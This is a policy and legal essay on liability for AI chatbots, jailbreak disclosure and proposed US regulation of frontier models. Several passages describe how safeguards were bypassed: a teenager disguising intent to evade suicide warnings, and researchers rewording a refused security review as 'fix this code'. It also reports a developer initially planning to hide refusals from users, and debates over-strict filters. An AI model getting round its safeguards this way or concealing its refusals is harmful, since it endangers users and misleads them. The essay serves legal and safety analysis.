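In its motion to dismiss parts of the New York Times's suit, OpenAI (2024) argued that ordinarily nobody can use ChatGPT "to serve up Times articles at will". It accused the newspaper of having "paid someone to hack OpenAI's products". ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI moves to dismiss New York Times suit* (2024) quotes OpenAI's claim that the person needed tens of thousands of attempts and exploited a bug with deceptive prompts. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Says New York Times ‘Hacked’ ChatGPT to Build Copyright Lawsuit* (2024) notes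 that OpenAI did not accuse the newspaper of breaking any anti-hacking law.

The newspaper answered that it had needed only the first few words or sentences of its articles to make GPT-4 produce the rest, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Refutes OpenAI’s Claim of Hacking ChatGPT Prompts* (2024). If so, "hacking" is a poor description, because a reader stopped by a paywall can often see an article's opening lines and could paste them into a chatbot. But the number of attempts still matters. If 100 examples took 20,000 attempts, the success rate was 0.5%, which would support OpenAI's claim that few people read the newspaper this way.

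A copyright owner doesn't infringe its own copyright by copying its own articles, so The New York Times's tests of ChatGPT could not alone show that OpenAI had contributed to infringement by users. Judge Sidney Stein of the US District Court for the Southern District of New York still let that claim proceed in *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation* (2025). IPWatchdog's *New York Judge Keeps Key Aspects of Suit Against OpenAI Alive* (2025) quotes his reasoning that the newspaper's many examples, together with "widely publicized" infringement by users, made it plausible that other people had infringed too. At that stage he had to assume that the complaints were true, so he did not decide whether the newspaper had manipulated ChatGPT. The Supreme Court's later ruling in *Cox* makes the claim harder to win, because knowing about users' infringement is no longer enough.

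The case is now part of a larger group of lawsuits before Stein. Hendrix's *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (2026) reports that the parties asked him in September 2026 to decide the fair use question without a trial, and that he accepted 56 briefs from outsiders on 6 November. The Authors Guild's *Fair Use Goes to the Judge* (2026) reported on 24 November that the briefs in the authors' related case were complete and that the court had not yet scheduled a hearing.

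In an outside brief described by Rijo (2026) in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, the Wikimedia Foundation argues that training ChatGPT was likely fair use, but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers likely is not. Blaming users can't solve this problem, because an ordinary question can trigger that kind of copying.

### Raine v. OpenAI

In *Raine v. OpenAI*, OpenAI blames Adam Raine, who died by suicide in April 2025 at age 16. His family sued that August, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. In the complaint, they argue that OpenAI could have identified and stopped dangerous conversations, directed him to help and flagged his messages for human review, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*.

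OpenAI denied responsibility in a filing that November. Futurism quotes its claim that the harm resulted at least partly from Raine's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT. According to Gizmodo, the company says he broke its terms, which required parental permission and prohibited users from bypassing safety measures. The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide* reports that OpenAI also says ChatGPT directed him to sources of help more than 100 times and that he disguised his intentions to get past the warnings.

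The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI was shifting blame onto a teenager for using the product as the company had programmed it (Storyboard18's *OpenAI says teen circumvented ChatGPT safeguards before suicide*).

The terms of use do little to show that the misuse was unforeseeable, because a company that forbids users to bypass its safeguards evidently expects some of them to try. The 100 referrals are more useful to OpenAI, because they show that the safeguards often worked. But they may also help the family, since OpenAI arguably had grounds to end the conversation or alert someone if its system detected danger that many times.

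No court has decided between these arguments. On 3 February 2026, San Francisco Superior Court coordinated *Raine* with 11 other cases about harm from ChatGPT and stayed them all until a trial judge took over (*Order Re*, 2026). By July there were about two dozen such cases, and lawyers expected 50 or more (Swift, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026). Judge Ethan Schulman appointed lead lawyers for the plaintiffs in August (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). The families were still pursuing the cases on 1 December (KQED, *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco*).

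### Foreseeable misuse

A maker usually has to design for foreseeable misuse, which is misuse it did not intend but should have expected, given how people behave. In California, misuse is a complete defence to a product liability claim only if it was the sole cause of the harm and so extraordinary that the maker could not reasonably have foreseen it. Otherwise, a jury can reduce the damages by the user's share of the fault. If a jury valued a claim at $1 million and found the user 30% responsible, the company would pay $700,000.

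According to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), the *Raine* family also relies on what an ordinary customer would expect from a safe product. Under that test, what people reasonably believe a chatbot will do when a teenager confides in it matters more than a rule deep in the terms of use.

A developer's excuse that it did not foresee a bypass weakens as the bypass becomes known. The excuse is plausible if one specialist found the technique after weeks of work, but hardly so once the specialist has reported it, and even less so once thousands of people have copied it from a forum. The dispute is then about how quickly a careful company would have fixed the problem and what it should have done in the meantime, such as switching off the affected feature.

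Developers can still dispute what they should have foreseen. In a Florida case about the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. A company may foresee that someone will misuse its chatbot for violence without being able to identify that person. How far that inability excuses the company depends on whether its safeguards should have caught the warning signs in the conversation.

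*AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) cites legal scholars' warning that a company may avoid documenting risks because the record could later help plaintiffs prove negligence. The paper suggests that the same fear may lead companies to ignore jailbreak reports. Ignoring a report is a poor legal strategy, however, because the sender keeps a copy and a court can ask what the company should have known.

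### One bypass under four regimes

In February 2027, a student posts a prompt that makes a company's chatbot stop refusing requests it should refuse. The company blocks the prompt nine days later. By then, one user abroad has obtained controlled technical data, a second has copied a chapter of a novel and a third has made a nude image of a colleague. A fourth, in Germany, has burned his hands following instructions for a dangerous chemical experiment.

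Civil liability under US export law is strict, so the company may owe a penalty over the technical data even if it designed the filter carefully. The statutory maximum is $300,000 per violation before adjustment for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction if that is higher. Reporting the violation voluntarily and fixing the weakness quickly could reduce the penalty. If officials think the model is too dangerous, they can also restrict it before proving a violation, as they did in June.

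The novelist can sue the company in the United States for direct infringement over the leaked chapter. The company would reply that the user made the copy, and the bypass supports this argument because it shows that the user worked to obtain the text. The novelist would answer that the model supplied the words. If the novelist wins and chooses statutory damages, the usual range is $750 to $30,000 for the work, or up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. The company can therefore afford one leak, but the greater danger is that the leak damages its fair use defence in a case covering millions of works.

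Under the EU image ban, the single picture matters less than the prompt that produced it. Once anyone can reuse that prompt to get around the safeguard, the authority will ask whether the company should have found the jailbreak in testing and whether nine days was too slow a response. A company with good records may only have to finish the repair. One that ignored the student's earlier warnings could be fined up to 7% of its turnover and have to switch off image editing.

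The man with burned hands can claim compensation under the EU's new product liability rules if he proves a defect or can rely on one of the presumptions. A court can reduce or refuse his compensation because he was careless. If he had injured a neighbour instead, his part in the accident would not reduce the company's liability to the neighbour.

### Are people free to look for failures?

A condition that safeguards must keep working is of little use unless somebody keeps looking for failures and can report them. Developers do some of this themselves, but outsiders find many jailbreaks, and the law and the companies' own rules often discourage outsiders from looking for or reporting them.

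OpenAI and Anthropic pay outsiders for jailbreaks that get their models to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Barton-Cooper and Gleave explain that researchers must first be accepted into these bug bounty programmes and sign a confidentiality agreement. Anthropic's agreement bars them from disclosing "any jailbreaks/vulnerabilities (even resolved ones)" without the company's consent. A researcher who finds that the same technique works on a rival's model may not be free to warn the rival.

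After the June shutdown, Anthropic opened a separate channel for reporting jailbreaks that get Fable 5 to help with hacking. It pays nothing, but anyone can use it without signing a confidentiality agreement. Reporters may tell other affected companies, and may publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference from the weapons programme to outside pressure, since hacking jailbreaks pose no greater risk than weapons ones.

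Other developers may have no proper channel for reporting jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent a universal jailbreak to the safety address of xAI, Grok's developer, with redacted evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

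Testers also face legal risk. The main US anti-hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes access to a computer without authorisation. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people do not break this law merely by misusing information they were entitled to access. Someone who types a jailbreak prompt into their own account is therefore probably safe from prosecution, even if the prompt breaks the terms of use, but they are less safe if they open a new account after the company has banned them. Since 2022 the Justice Department has told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research, but that policy doesn't stop a company from suing, and it may not cover tests for harmful content that have little to do with computer security.

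US copyright law separately forbids circumventing technical measures that control access to a protected work. It is unclear whether a refusal is such a measure. In 2024, the US Copyright Office declined to recommend an exemption for research on generative AI, largely because it thought the researchers' difficulties came from the companies' rules and account bans. If that is right, an exemption would not have solved the researchers' main problem, which is that a company can cut off the people who test its model.

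Employees have somewhat better protection. SB 53 bars large developers from retaliating when staff responsible for assessing critical safety risks report certain dangers, but it doesn't protect freelance testers.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want confidentiality agreements to let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set waiting period, and report to governments and other affected developers at any time. They also propose an independent clearinghouse that would receive jailbreaks, grade them, warn every affected company at once and publish how long each fix took. Software security has had a similar body, the CERT Coordination Center, since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws into that centre's process, but the tool still depends on developers choosing to respond.

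A clearinghouse would not by itself protect testers from lawsuits or account bans. Legislators could add a safe harbour for people who test in good faith, avoid harming others and keep dangerous details private until the developer has had time to fix the flaw. The safe harbour would have to exclude people who use a jailbreak to do harm and then call themselves researchers. Legislators could also require developers of the models that pose the gravest risks to accept reports and answer them by a deadline.

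## Should permission to deploy rest on refusals?

The argument for safeguard conditions has three premises and a conclusion:

- Some AI capabilities are too dangerous to offer to anyone who opens an account.
- Refusals can withhold those capabilities and leave the rest of the model usable.
- Developers will keep their refusals strong if weak ones cost them permission to offer the model.
- The law should therefore permit such a model only while its refusals work.

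The conclusion also depends on an unstated assumption, that no other measure would do the job better or at lower cost.

### Can attackers get the same help elsewhere?

Even critics of the June order against Fable 5 accept that a model can be too dangerous for open access. In *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) acknowledge that if the guardrails failed on a model with Mythos's hacking ability, it could help a hostile actor attack fragile financial and infrastructure systems. But they doubt that restricting American models keeps such abilities from anyone.

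The security experts' open letter made a similar objection. Its organiser, Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, said in *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos* (Hendrix, 2026) that Mythos was probably the best model for finding bugs, but that other models had already overtaken human experts in 2025. Within days of the order, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model. Stamos put it only slightly behind Claude Opus 4.8 on many coding tasks, though nobody had yet tested its hacking ability.

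In *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, Mozilla's chief technology officer, Krikorian, cites a simulated cyberattack that GPT-5.5 completed in two of ten attempts and Mythos Preview, an earlier Mythos model, completed in three. With so few attempts, the difference could easily be chance. The result also doesn't show how the newer Mythos 5 would have done, and Krikorian accepts that nobody has proved parity.

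Suppose 100 people want a model's help with an attack, and 60 of them could get equally good help from an open-weight model. Perfect refusals would then keep that help from only 40. The objection that people can turn to substitutes completely defeats the case for refusals only if those substitutes are as good and as easy to use.

The administration's best reply was that no other model on the market exceeded the level Mythos had reached. Krikorian also concedes that export controls can provide "friction and time", which defenders can use to repair their software. But this reply weakens as other models catch up, and Stamos expected Chinese open-weight models to be far ahead of Mythos within a year. A safeguard condition should therefore lapse, or at least loosen, once comparable help is freely available.

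### Can refusals separate harm from help?

In hacking, a harmful request often looks just like a useful one. According to CEPA, a transatlantic policy institute, the researchers behind the June report combined open-source code that had known vulnerabilities with code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems, so they asked it to "fix this code" instead. A model that refused that request would be of little use to programmers.

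Stamos would let models find individual bugs but not write complete, working chains of exploits. He says the Amazon researchers never got Fable 5 to search a huge codebase for hours and then write a full attack, a task at which Mythos excels. His rule would allow most defensive work. But an attacker could request the pieces one at a time and assemble them, so developers would still have to watch for patterns across many requests.

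Defenders lose a lot when filters are too strict. Krikorian writes that the Firefox team fixed 271 bugs in a single release with early access to Mythos Preview. That is good evidence that defenders need such models, but the team had special access, so it doesn't show that the public needs a model without refusals. By late May, Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 flaws in open-source projects, and only 97, about 6%, had patches. This backlog gives some support to restricting access for a while, because attackers can exploit unpatched flaws.

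Biologists have a similar complaint about Fable 5's filters. The best way to address both complaints is to give vetted professionals a version that refuses fewer requests.

A developer may also refuse requests for commercial reasons. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #75* reports that Anthropic's Fable 5 limits its help with developing advanced AI. Anthropic said it was worried about AI speeding up its own development, while critics suspected the company wanted to hold back competitors. Anthropic at first planned to hide these refusals from users, but dropped the idea after a backlash. A safeguard condition should therefore name the harms it covers, so that companies can't claim that commercially motivated refusals are legally required.

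### Is imperfect resistance good enough?

Anthropic and many security experts think no developer can make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that all software has vulnerabilities that need patching, and asks whether the government now has a "kill-switch" it can use whenever someone finds a vulnerability.

This objection defeats a law that requires perfect refusals, but not one that requires strong refusals and quick repairs. The comparison with software is also limited, because a patch protects a computer from future attacks, but a developer can't take back instructions for a weapon once someone has them. Where a single answer could contribute to mass deaths, even a small failure rate may be too high, and the model may need tighter limits on who can use it.

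The best argument for intervening when refusals fail is the Center for AI Safety's point that Anthropic itself thought the model too risky to release without them. A company that relies on the model's refusals to justify releasing it has little reason to object when officials ask whether they work.

### Does a legal condition give developers the right incentive?

A legal condition can improve refusals only if developers can strengthen them with more effort. The UK's AI Security Institute found that robustness depends mainly on how much effort developers put in. In a September letter to Senate leaders, published by the advocacy group ARI (2026), Consumer Reports, FAR.AI and other organisations argued that voluntary transparency would keep falling short without binding federal standards. They wanted the government to set those standards because a company that writes its own rules can make them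 easy to meet.

A badly designed condition can also discourage companies from being honest. Stamos thinks Anthropic was partly to blame for the June order because it presented Mythos as far beyond every other model. If officials rely on what a company says about its model's dangers, its competitors have an incentive to say less about theirs. Independent testing of every leading model would weaken that incentive.

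### Favouritism and customers' trust

R Street objects that the government used export controls selectively against a company it disliked, without published criteria, and did not restrict GPT-5.5 even though the same technique worked on it. R Street adds that any future administration could use the same power against any laboratory it finds inconvenient.

Sacks denied that Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon played a part, but nobody outside the government can check this without written criteria. Stamos contrasts the order with US regulators grounding a Boeing plane, where Boeing knows why and what it must do to get the plane flying again.

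Sudden orders also worry customers. Stamos cites the security engineer Niels Provos, who argues that companies now need an open-weight model as a backup. Graylin and Rosenwasser note that the Japanese laboratory Sakana advertises a model free of "the risk of export controls". They also report that Chinese open-weight models have grown on OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many models. These models had less than 2% of its traffic in late 2024 and about 61% of usage among its top models in 2026. That growth began long before June and owes much to low prices, so it is weak evidence that the order did damage.

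Rasser, who wants a permanent review agency, has the best reply to both worries. He argues that companies can plan for a scheduled 30-day review, and that it could run alongside the testing they already do. China's experience supports him, since more than 700 models had completed its filing process by the end of 2025 and its AI industry kept growing fast.

Critics fear that such an agency would come to serve the industry it regulates. Rasser answers that the June process was worse, because a competitor's private report to a cabinet secretary started it. He would give the agency's leaders fixed, staggered terms, require them to publish unclassified findings, and make Congress renew the agency periodically. A president could still appoint friends, but favouritism would be easier to see.

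### What could cover the failures of refusals?

**Limiting access to vetted users** prevents jailbreaks by strangers, because they can't reach the model. It also reduces the harm from mistaken refusals, since approved defenders and scientists can use a version that refuses less. It fails if the developer approves the wrong organisation or someone steals an approved account. R Street adds that an American user can forward the answers to a foreigner.

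**Removing dangerous knowledge from the training data** works even if every refusal fails, because a jailbreak can't extract what the model never learned and can't work out for itself. It could also work for open-weight models. It suits narrow subjects, such as methods for enhancing a particular virus, much better than hacking because, as Stamos points out, a model that writes code has to understand security flaws to avoid creating them.

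Staged release limits the harm from jailbreaks that testers missed. If a developer starts with 1,000 users and one of them finds a universal jailbreak in the first week, far fewer people can exploit it before the developer fixes it. Staged release does little about a jailbreak that someone discovers a year later, and nothing for an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

**Liability or compulsory insurance without prior permission** covers harm that has already happened, including harm from plainly worded requests that the model should have refused. An insurer would have a reason to test the safeguards before setting a price. But a company can't pay for a catastrophe that costs more than it and its insurer are worth, and victims may not be able to trace an attack to a particular model. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026),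 a commentary on one proposed framework, treats liability for severe harms as the backstop that would make a developer face consequences for failing in its other duties. It warns that someone still has to turn this principle into a workable standard.

**Responses scaled to the severity of a bypass** cover the danger that officials overreact to a trivial failure or have no suitable response to a serious one. Rasser proposes four steps:

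- For a narrow jailbreak, the developer patches the model and monitors it.
- If misuse gives attackers moderate help, the developer may keep offering the model on conditions such as narrower access and more detailed logs.
- If users can bypass the safeguards on a high-risk capability, the government temporarily restricts access until the developer fixes them.
- For an acute national security threat, the government issues an emergency order and begins a classified review.

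On the public evidence, the bypass in Amazon's report belongs on the lowest step. Officials who thought the bypass exposed Mythos's full abilities would have put it on the third or fourth step. The scheme therefore works only if someone independent decides how serious a bypass is.

Another proposal, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), would have government agencies define hazard levels for AI, similar to biosafety levels for laboratories, and the safeguards each level requires. Developers would then know before release how strong their models' refusals had to be.

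### Three measures before Congress

According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), members of Congress had three serious proposals for regulating the most advanced models in early December 2026. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described an earlier Senate draft that would have overridden state AI laws, but none of the three proposals would override stronger state laws.

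Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. The July version, which Trahan has since revised, required developers to publish reports on a model's capabilities, restrictions and risks, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). The test for blocking a model is how dangerous it is, which depends on both its capabilities and its safeguards, because good refusals make a capable model less dangerous to release.

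Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on 3 December, would require approval before the release of an advanced model, with testing by independent organisations. A model's capabilities would determine whether it needs approval, but the decision would presumably depend on its safeguards too. This is the closest of the three to a true licence. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that such an approval requirement is only as effective as the agency's capacity to keep up with new releases.

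The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, is the only one with a Republican sponsor. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before anyone uses them, even internally. The Commerce Secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous, and models would have to meet government safety standards, so the legal test covers both capabilities and safeguards. The draft also includes a separate power to limit how fast capabilities grow, which doesn't concern safeguards. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

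Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months, a delay that Hashim and colleagues call its biggest problem. Its emergency powers would start almost immediately, for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Bureau of AI objects in *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* that recent proposals for emergency shutdowns don't define the triggers, which was also a complaint about the June order.

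None of the three is law. Bills lapse if Congress hasn't passed them when its term ends in early January, so their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

### Amodei's plan and the charge of regulatory capture

Amodei set out his own plan in November 2026 in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He called for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the laboratories and government power to block risky training. He also proposed waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

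The waiting period and the power to block training mainly concern capabilities. Refusals could hardly satisfy either, because a model gains most of its abilities before the developer teaches it to refuse, and the developer's staff may use a version without the public filters. The risk assessments and outside testing could cover both capabilities and safeguards.

Anthropic had already circulated a more cautious draft bill in Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model under the draft only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. This test also measures capabilities and safeguards together,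 since working refusals can keep a dangerous model below the threshold. On the public evidence, Amazon's bypass would have fallen far short of that threshold. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) argues that the draft might make dangerous releases legally harder to stop than they are now.

Axios reported in December that Sacks had called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". The charge better fits the earlier draft, which would have overridden some state laws and allowed laboratories to pay their own evaluators. The November plan's limits on training and on using new models would bind Anthropic itself, as one of the leading developers. Even so, a large company can afford assessments and resident evaluators more easily than a small competitor. Legislators can reduce that advantage by exempting smaller developers. According to *Congress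 moves at tech pace*, the July version of the FRONTIER Act required safety frameworks and annual audits only from companies with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years.
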